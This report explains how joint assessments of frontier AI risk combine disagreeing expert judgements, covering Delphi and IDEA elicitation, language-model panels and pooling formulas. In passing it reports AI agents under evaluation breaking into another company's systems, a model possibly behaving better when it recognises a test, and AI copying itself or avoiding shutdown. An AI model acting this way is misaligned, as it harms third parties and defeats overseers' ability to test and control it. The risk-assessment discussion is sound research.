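# How joint assessments of frontier AI risk combine the judgements of experts who disagree

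## Who assesses frontier AI risk together, and what they disagree about

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. Developers, governments and researchers try to estimate how much harm such systems could do if criminals misuse them, if someone steals them, or if they act in ways nobody intended. A joint assessment is an estimate to which two or more independent parties contribute judgements or evidence. Each person or organisation that gives a judgement is an assessor, and whoever turns the judgements into one report is the coordinator.

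Developers know their own systems best but have an interest in a reassuring result, while outsiders without that interest usually lack the facts. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and that a developer who shares them can still influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed that developers and outside evaluators join one international body, partly because there were few evaluators and their incentives were poor. Political support for outside assessment has since grown. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed independent assessments in a joint text in November 2026, but that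 the French presidency gave no timetable and specified no sanctions.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards or further review are needed, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, describes the usual sequence. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

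A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for the company that develops the Claude models. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's misaligned actions (actions against its developer's intentions) would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

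### Four forms of joint assessment

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR wrote the conclusion itself, and the companies had a right of approval only over their own non-public information.

More often the developer writes the conclusion and an outsider assesses it in an external review. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had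 counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence available since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Government institutes also test models together. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members agreed on six properties of a good risk assessment. It should be:

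- actionable, so that its results can guide safeguards, for instance by comparing the risk with a tolerance level;
- transparent in its methods and results, as far as confidentiality allows;
- comprehensive, in that it connects test results to real-world harms;
- multistakeholder, with experts from industry, academia, government and civil society;
- iterative, with repeats before and after release;
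- reproducible, so that independent evaluators can check it.

The members also raised the possibility of joint risk assessments. Each remained free to run and adapt its own assessments and to make its own trade-offs between risk and benefit. The statement contains no procedure for when two institutes examine the same model and disagree.

The same network, under a newer name, has since run its third joint test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes and government offices from nine jurisdictions tested AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led on cyberattacks. Singapore also led the analysis of its strand, to which everyone contributed, and the participants issued one common report. The institutes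 divided the analysis of the cyber strand among themselves, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The participants cared more about how to test agents than about the scores, so any disagreement mattered less.

An international scientific panel surveys evidence produced mostly by others, and its members write the conclusion. The United Nations set up one such panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025 with 40 experts from every region. They serve three-year terms independently of any government or company, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. (The International AI Safety Report is also a survey by scientists, with its own procedures.) The UN panel's first thematic brief covered an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face,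 a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as reassurance.

### The parts of a risk judgement

"The risk is very low" is a short sentence for a long chain of judgements. An assessor has to decide what the system can do, what it tends to do, whether the safeguards would hold, and how bad the outcome would be if they did not. For harm that a system causes on its own initiative, one can write the chain roughly as a product:

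risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries) × severity

For misuse, "tries" becomes "a person tries and the system complies". METR calls the three probabilities means, motive and opportunity.

Two assessors can agree on the overall risk while disagreeing about the probabilities that are multiplied to get it. Suppose Ada thinks a model has a 10% chance of being able to sabotage its developer, a 50% chance of trying if it is able, and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Ben's figures are 80%, 5% and 25%. Both arrive at 1%, and a joint report could publish that number with their approval but hide their disagreement. If the developer then builds a successor that is certainly able to sabotage it, and the other figures stay the same, Ada's estimate rises to 10% and Ben's to 1.25%.

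METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests of what the model tends to do. METR thought the model might behave better when it recognises a test, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also said that it would have been less confident in the conclusion without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. That record is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, to which the doubts about the tests would still apply.

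Even in a simple test, it is hard to separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do. In the joint exercise, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Seah and colleagues concede that frequent technical failures made it hard to tell how safely the agents would behave once they became more capable.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Assessors can disagree about any of these parts for quite different reasons, and it helps to know the reason before anyone orders more tests. For example, suppose a developer wants to release a hypothetical model called Larch.

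Some disagreements are over definitions. When Larch sends a patient's file to the patient's own doctor, one assessor counts it as a leak of personal data and another as a completed task. Running Larch another thousand times would not settle the disagreement. The institutes in the joint exercise faced this same question, and also whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some annotators forced a pass or fail where others preferred to mark a case as impossible to assess. With only 156 tasks for each model and language, three contested tasks moved a pass rate by about two percentage points. Discussion helped, and Seah and colleagues recommend that testers agree on criteria for ambiguous tasks before they begin.

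Assessors can also agree on their terms but disagree about what the evidence shows. Larch refuses every dangerous request in testing, which one assessor takes as a sign of good behaviour and another as a sign that Larch recognised the test. Another hundred refusals would fit both explanations equally well, but a test for which the two explanations predict different results can settle the disagreement. METR asked for this kind of data when it called for a deeper investigation of whether Claude recognises tests.

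Assessors can also disagree about forecasts. For example, one expects Larch's successor to run a whole cyberattack unaided within a year, and another expects this to take three years. Data will settle this kind of disagreement too, but it will come late. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a theme of the UN panel's preliminary report is that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has gone.

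The remaining disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Both assessors put the chance that Larch contributes to a mass-casualty attack at one in 10,000 a year, but only one of them would release it. More measurement can't resolve this, because they already agree on the size of the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows established standards in separating risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which decides whether that is tolerable. The institutes' 2024 statement keeps the same separation in practice by offering a shared scientific basis for the analysis and leaving the trade-offs to each member.

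### Which kinds dominate

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide evidence on how common each kind is. For *Why They Disagree*, they collected what guests said about AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and to label every premise as factual, causal, a forecast, a definition or an evaluation. Two models did each task separately, and a third merged their work.

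The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. Within those 7,526 pairs, the researchers looked for root disagreements, meaning disagreements that do not depend on any other. The table compares the average make-up of these roots with that of the arguments themselves.

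| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so of the root causes of disagreement. The guests cited many facts in their arguments but seldom disagreed about them. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled in the long run, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

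In the terms used for Larch, causal and factual disputes both concern what the evidence shows, and together they make up 59% of the roots. With forecasts included, about 85% of the roots are of a kind that evidence could in principle settle. Koçak and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements and forecasts can shift as evidence accumulates, while disagreements over definitions or values call for translation, reframing or negotiation. Even disagreements that evidence could settle may persist in practice. The researchers cite an earlier project in which opposing experts did months of structured work together. That project also traced their differences to causal models and forecasts, but produced little convergence.

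The mix also depends on the topic. When the guests discussed jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the roots of disagreement. On AI companionship, values and definitions seemed to matter more, though the sample was too small to be sure.

It is doubtful how well these figures apply to joint assessments. Podcast guests talk about AI in general, whereas an assessor may have to say whether one model is safe enough to release next month. That question depends directly on how much risk is acceptable, so disagreements about acceptable risk probably make up more than 11% of the total in joint assessments. Definitions probably matter more too, given the trouble the institutes had scoring their agents. The method is also limited because speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, and the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted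 arguments, but they were checking the extraction, not how the models sorted the disagreements.

### Pool, record or arbitrate

Suppose three assessors put the chance that Larch causes some serious harm at 1%, 2% and 30%. The coordinator can pool the figures with a formula, but the choice of formula matters a good deal, since the median is 2% and the mean is 11%. The coordinator can also record the disagreement by printing the 30% and that assessor's reasons beside the main conclusion. METR does this in a separate document when it reviews Anthropic's reports. Or the coordinator can arbitrate by examining the reasons behind each figure, deciding how far the evidence supports them, and defending that decision in writing.

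These treatments suit some disagreements better than others. Pooling assumes that all three assessors mean the same harm. If the assessor who gave 30% counts every misdirected email and the others don't, the mean of 11% doesn't estimate the probability of any one harm. Arbitration suits a dispute over what the evidence shows, where one reading can be better than another. A coordinator who arbitrates a dispute over acceptable risk is setting policy. A coordinator without the authority to do that should record the positions and pass them to the people who have it.

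## How experts are questioned, and what discussion changes

The figures assessors give depend on how the questions are asked. An assessor who has just heard a well-known colleague say "2%" will tend to give a figure near 2%. Another may misread the question without anyone noticing. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for questioning experts that is meant to limit such errors and leaves a written record of the experts' reasons. AI researchers have borrowed two such procedures, Delphi and IDEA, from other fields.

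### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe its usual course:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate, with reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasoning of the outliers.
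3. Each expert privately revises the estimate or keeps it.
4. The facilitator repeats the cycle until the estimates settle or the planned rounds run out.

The private first round keeps the first or loudest speaker from setting the starting point for everyone else. Because answers are anonymous, experts are less able to defer to rank and can change their minds with less embarrassment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Delphi lessens conformity and the effects of status, and that exchanging reasons removes disagreement that arises only because people misunderstood a definition. One drawback is that circulating a summary of the group's figures also shows outliers how far they are from the rest.

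Delphi is also too slow for a developer that wants to release a model next month. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. In nuclear safety, the American regulator's assessment of five power plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

### What 272 experts agreed on

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and asked them about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous abilities. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous comments. The survey filled in their previous answers, which they could change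 or keep. A total of 214 experts finished all three rounds.

Each expert judged how severe each risk would be in the five years to 2030 by spreading 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments added no further safeguards. Dangerous capabilities was rated highest at 21.5%, just above AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With practical, affordable safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

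These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the threshold for "catastrophic" is fairly low. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion would count, so two experts who both say 20% may be thinking of very different events. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do.

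The researchers set a test of consensus for two other questions: who is most vulnerable to each risk, and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of the answers had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match the median exactly. The experts mostly agreed that users and the general public are the most vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI bear the main responsibility. They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as about equally responsible.

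Experts agreed much less in the middle of the scale. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the items passed the test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes. The scale itself probably accounts for part of the difference. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, at least half the answers must be 5, which is close to 60%. If the median is 3, answers can fall on either side, and far fewer than half may be exactly 3.

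The researchers did not apply a consensus test to severity. There, the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past losses give some guidance. The experts didn't agree much on priorities either. When each picked three top concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have got if they had picked at random.

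Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual and disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values. For example, whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for harm done by its customers' AI agents depends on where one thinks liability belongs, and another round of charts won't change that. They describe such disagreements as ones "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves".

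Their article reports how far the experts agreed at the end of the three rounds, but not how much their views had changed since the first. It therefore doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the feedback and how much was there from the start. Also, 58 people left early, and if experts in the minority were more likely to leave, agreement would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

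### IDEA and its four-step question

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which the experts talk to one another. They study the question and make private estimates, discuss the results as a group, and then make a second private estimate. The discussion is meant to expose misreadings and let the experts share facts, and those who weren't convinced can say so in their second estimate. The coordinator combines the second estimates with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. Another procedure, the Sheffield framework (SHELF), has the group settle on one judgement instead.

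SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, uses IDEA to estimate the numbers in its risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a type of attack down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage. They first estimate these values without AI assistance for the attackers, then ask experts how the values would change if attackers had a language model of a given ability.

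Each expert would imagine a different model if "ability" had no concrete meaning, so SaferAI ties it to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. SaferAI typically names one coding task and asks the expert to assume that it's the hardest the model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates how likely a cybercrime group with full access to that model is to develop a certain kind of malware. The expert answers the same question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating test performance to risk.

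For each point on the curve, the expert gives four answers:

- a best guess;
- the lowest plausible value;
- the highest plausible value;
- how confident she is that the true value lies between those two.

The last question guards against overconfidence, because people asked for a range that is 90% certain to contain the answer tend to give one that is too narrow. With the four-step question, the expert chooses a range she finds natural and then says how much she trusts it. Suppose her best guess is 40%, her range is 30% to 60%, and she is 60% confident in it. The coordinator can then widen the range to a common level of confidence. One simple way is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 25% to 70%. SaferAI instead fits a probability curve to the expert's answers. Both methods distinguish her answer from the bolder claim of a colleague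 who gives the same range with 90% confidence.

A model with 20 values to estimate, five levels of ability and four answers for each combination would need 400 answers in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues spread the rounds out so that the experts don't tire, and they skip any probability that was already above 85% without AI, since it has little room to rise. Even so, one risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. The experts also get some practice in stating probabilities. During the discussion, superforecasters (people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments) question the experts' reasons.

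### Whether the procedures improve the estimates

Murray and colleagues say that the four-step question reduces overconfidence, but they didn't test this themselves. A test would put the four-step question to one group and a plain request for a range to another, then count how often each group's ranges contained the true value. Nobody knows the true value for SaferAI's questions. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm AI has caused, which makes it hard to validate any risk model. Saeri and colleagues had no comparison group either, since all their experts went through the same rounds. The case for using these procedures on AI risk therefore depends on how well they work in fields where someone can check the answers later, and on the assumption that AI experts make the same mistakes as experts in those fields.

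In SaferAI's process, a specialist reviews the researchers' figures for the world without AI before the experts estimate AI's effect. A busy reviewer might approve those figures without checking them, so the researchers ran a small experiment. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. That's encouraging, but he was only one person, and the experiment tested whether he read carefully rather than whether discussion improves estimates.

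An earlier SaferAI project, which Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, provides less comforting evidence. Two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from language models of increasing ability, starting from 25% without any help. Each panel made two rounds of estimates. Both thought the risk would rise with the model's ability, but their figures were 16.6 percentage points apart on average. Whatever its effect within each panel, the second round didn't bring the two panels to the same answer. Readers of a report based on only one panel would not have known about the disagreement.

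### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts in Delphi with language models to make it cheap enough to repeat. In their Scalable Delphi, five copies of a model each play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and give an estimate with reasons. Another copy acts as the mediator and sends back an anonymous summary, and they then revise their estimates.

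Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of such estimates on questions with known answers. They took published success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one result at a time, and had the panel predict it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predictions and true values was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

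They also checked whether the panel was using the evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets. Telling the panel which agents were involved restored most of the accuracy, while describing only the benchmark barely helped. So the panel was relying mostly on its knowledge of each agent's strength. That is a sensible way to predict a test score, but it's much less clear that it would help estimate how often criminals will attack hospitals.

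These accuracy tests have a more basic limit as evidence for Delphi, because they did not test whether the rounds of discussion improve predictions. For each prediction, the researchers averaged the answers that five panellists gave in a single round, with no feedback or revision. The good scores therefore show only that language models can predict benchmark results from a well-prepared briefing.

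Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared their panels with human ones. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one human panel on average, while Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points away from the same panel. SaferAI had tried a simpler version, with five simulated experts and no discussion, and also found close agreement with one of two human groups. But when two human panels are 16.6 points apart, coming close to one of them isn't a very demanding test.

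The models agreed with human experts less often on questions that went further beyond known cases. In SaferAI's later study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, the models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of the number of attackers and attacks were not. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an exercise led by Jonathan Bamber, in which ice-sheet specialists estimated future sea-level rise. For 2050 under strong warming, both model panels gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

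The method's biggest practical advantage is that a coordinator can rerun it. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations made after the original exercise, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. Reconvening the human specialists to consider them would have taken months. For now, a model panel seems most useful before the coordinator consults the experts, for finding badly worded questions and showing which evidence an estimate depends on.

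### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that it grew out of a forecasting tournament the year before, where AI specialists gave much higher probabilities of human extinction from AI than superforecasters did, and neither side persuaded the other much. Some readers blamed this on a lack of time and of familiarity with the arguments. The new project gave a smaller group more time and a single subject.

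The project had 22 participants, 11 sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls.

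The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy would stay tiny for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
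| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

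The first of four explanations the researchers considered was that the participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also put in over twice as many hours as the other group but hardly changed their views.

The participants tested whether the two groups disagreed because they expected different things in the near future, which events could soon settle. They looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them, while the concerned group would worry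 less if years of progress passed without one. Yet for the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by around 5%.

Why so little? Part of the reason is arithmetic. To show how informative a good crux was for one person, the Institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the catastrophe at 25% and the crux event at 20%. If the event happens, her forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two bring her back to where she started:

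0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

In a parallel example, a sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if an event happens and to 0.41% if it doesn't. The chance that it happens is again 20%. Suppose both experts have the same event in mind. Their estimates would be 2.8 percentage points apart if it happens and 29.3 points apart if it doesn't. The average gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, or 24 points, the same as today.

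So the two sides can expect an event to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is. This holds even if one of its outcomes would nearly end the dispute. The Institute makes a similar point without the arithmetic, saying that if a single question were likely to remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. The 5% figure is therefore not a sign that the participants were bad at finding questions. They found informative ones, but mostly different ones for each side. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power, so an answer that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other group's view.

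The researchers found more support for their third explanation, that the groups disagreed about the long term. Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They also gave similar probabilities to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction, the death of half the population and a severe drop in well-being. But the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

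The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. This difference in worldview may well be the deepest source of the dispute, but the study can't separate it from professional background, because nearly all the sceptics were generalist forecasters and all the concerned participants were specialists. People whose job is prediction may have learned to distrust long theoretical arguments, whatever the subject.

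Agreement is probably more likely in a joint assessment of one model, because the assessors have test results and are considering the next few months rather than the year 2100. In the earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI even though they disagreed about extinction. But assessors who agree on every test result may still disagree about how far to trust an argument that goes beyond the tests, and eight weeks of careful discussion didn't settle that kind of disagreement in this study.

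### What discussion can repair

Discussion helps most when people have misread the question. In the ransomware study, experts estimated how much money a successful attack brings in. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts estimated the payment when a victim pays. Most of the simulated panellists began by multiplying the two numbers, which gives $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. The two groups appeared to disagree about ransoms because they were answering different questions. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, though Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were still well above it for the most capable AI.

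When experts interpret a question differently, a coordinator needs to rewrite it, because more rounds of feedback on the old wording might not help. Saeri and colleagues had this problem with one of their 24 risks, the possible mistreatment of AI systems. Their scale of harm covered only harm to people and institutions. Some experts thought they were assigning responsibility for harm to AI systems, others for harm to humans, and their comments showed that they were still interpreting the question differently. The researchers left the results for this risk out of their main charts. Reading the first-round comments and fixing the wording before the second round is probably one of the most useful things a coordinator can do.

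In discussion, one assessor can also tell the others a fact they have missed. The malware study ranked its tasks by how long the first human team had taken to solve them. Some of the human experts noticed that one task had taken far longer than its technical difficulty justified. An assessor who didn't know that would overrate any model that solved it. The simulated panels estimated a 51 to 61% chance that this level of ability would lead to successful malware, while the human panels estimated 30 to 39%. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the misleading solve time may explain the difference.

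Discussion can't settle a dispute over values or produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. Saeri and colleagues suggest that an adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experience gives little reason to expect this, at least for long-term risks. Its participants ended with a good account of why they disagreed, but their estimates barely changed. That account is still valuable to a coordinator because it shows which new evidence would matter to which experts.

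### Learning or conformity

Assessors may converge because they've learned something, or because disagreeing with the group is uncomfortable. Suppose the assessor who gave 30% for Larch sees that the others said 1% and 2%, and drops to 5%. The median is still 2%, but the mean falls from 11% to under 3%, and the panel looks fairly united. If she was the only one who had noticed signs that Larch recognises tests, the group has lost its best information.

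The human experts' answers in the ransomware study moved closer together between rounds, with their spread falling from 0.73 to 0.55 on Lorenz and Fritz's measure. The experts also ended up closer to the panel's average, though they did not mention it in their written reasons. Written reasons are therefore an incomplete record of why people change their estimates. The shift doesn't prove conformity, however, because people who find the same arguments convincing will also end up closer together.

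The simulated panels show more clearly that agreement within a panel can hide uncertainty. Different characters on a panel, all played by the same model, were 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round and only 0.5 after the mediator's summary, although they had little to learn from one another because they shared the same briefing and underlying knowledge. The same character played by two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat the first-round spread and the differences between models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. Human experts have more varied knowledge than five copies of one model, so more of their convergence is likely to come from learning, but the final figures don't show how much.

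The adversarial collaboration shows that people can go eight weeks without being won over by the other side, though each participant had ten allies, and loyalty to them may have helped keep the camps apart. In both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a change of mind by someone you trust suggests that important new evidence has appeared. They accept that it could also be simple deference and leave the matter for later research.

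A coordinator can take some simple precautions. The report can show the first-round figures beside the final ones. If there are enough experts, the coordinator can run two separate panels and compare their results. In the second round, the coordinator can send out the reasons without the numbers, so that nobody knows where the majority stands. If the estimates still converge, the arguments are probably the reason. Anyone who makes a large change should say what prompted it. If the assessor who dropped from 30% to 5% can point to a test result she hadn't seen, the new figure is better than the old one. If she can't, the coordinator should keep her 30% estimate and her original reasons in the report.

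## Combining estimates by formula

Assessors usually still disagree when the discussion ends, so a coordinator who wants a single pooled estimate has to calculate it. Suppose three assessors estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to a particular catastrophe within a year at 0.1%, 2% and 25%. The developer has promised to delay the release if the pooled estimate is above its action level of 5%.

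### Three formulas and one action level

The most familiar formula is the weighted mean of the probabilities, which statisticians call the linear pool. The coordinator gives each assessor a weight, makes sure the weights add up to 1, and adds up the weighted probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

With equal weights this is (0.1% + 2% + 25%) / 3, or 9.0%. The median is simply the middle estimate, 2%.

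The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, takes a little more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25% means odds of 1 to 3, 2% means 1 to 49, and 0.1% means 1 to 999. With three assessors, the coordinator multiplies their odds and takes the cube root:

pooled odds = (1/999 × 1/49 × 1/3)^(1/3) ≈ 1/52.8

Odds of 1 to 52.8 correspond to a probability of 1.9%. To weight the assessors unequally, the coordinator raises each assessor's odds to the power of that assessor's weight and multiplies the results.

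So the developer delays the release if the coordinator uses the mean and goes ahead if she uses either of the other formulas, even though the assessors' opinions are the same. A coordinator who picks the formula after seeing the estimates can pick the outcome, so she should commit to a formula beforehand.

The median and the geometric mean of odds are close here only by chance. The table shows the effect of one assessor giving a more extreme figure.

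| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 25% | 9.0% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 60% | 20.7% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 0.001%, 2%, 25% | 9.0% | 2% | 0.4% |

For rare events, the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimates. Dividing the lowest estimate by a hundred barely changes it, but reduces the geometric mean of odds by more than three quarters. If one assessor gives exactly 0%, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates.

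### When each formula is defensible

The mean makes sense when the assessors hold rival theories and the coordinator can't tell which is correct. If each of the three has a one-in-three chance of being right, the chance of the catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 9.0%. The mean also suits decisions based on expected harm, because expected harm rises in proportion to probability. But one careless or exaggerated answer can trigger action. If the other two assessors answer 0.1% and 2%, the third can push the mean over the 5% level with any answer above 12.9%.

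The median protects the panel against that, and against people who misread the question or misplaced the decimal point. But it also limits the influence of an outlier who is right. The assessor who said 25% could have said 99% without changing the median, even if she alone had seen a worrying test result. The median is also unstable when a panel has two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had 11 people in each camp, so one extra participant in either camp could have moved the overall median into that camp's range.

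The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the coordinator pools the estimates before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose another test result arrives, and all three assessors agree that it is four times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as it is if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, each of them multiplies her odds by four. The geometric mean of odds then rises from 1.9% to 7.0% in either order. The mean of the probabilities, however, is 21.7% if the assessors update before the coordinator pools, and 28.4% if she pools first and then updates the result.

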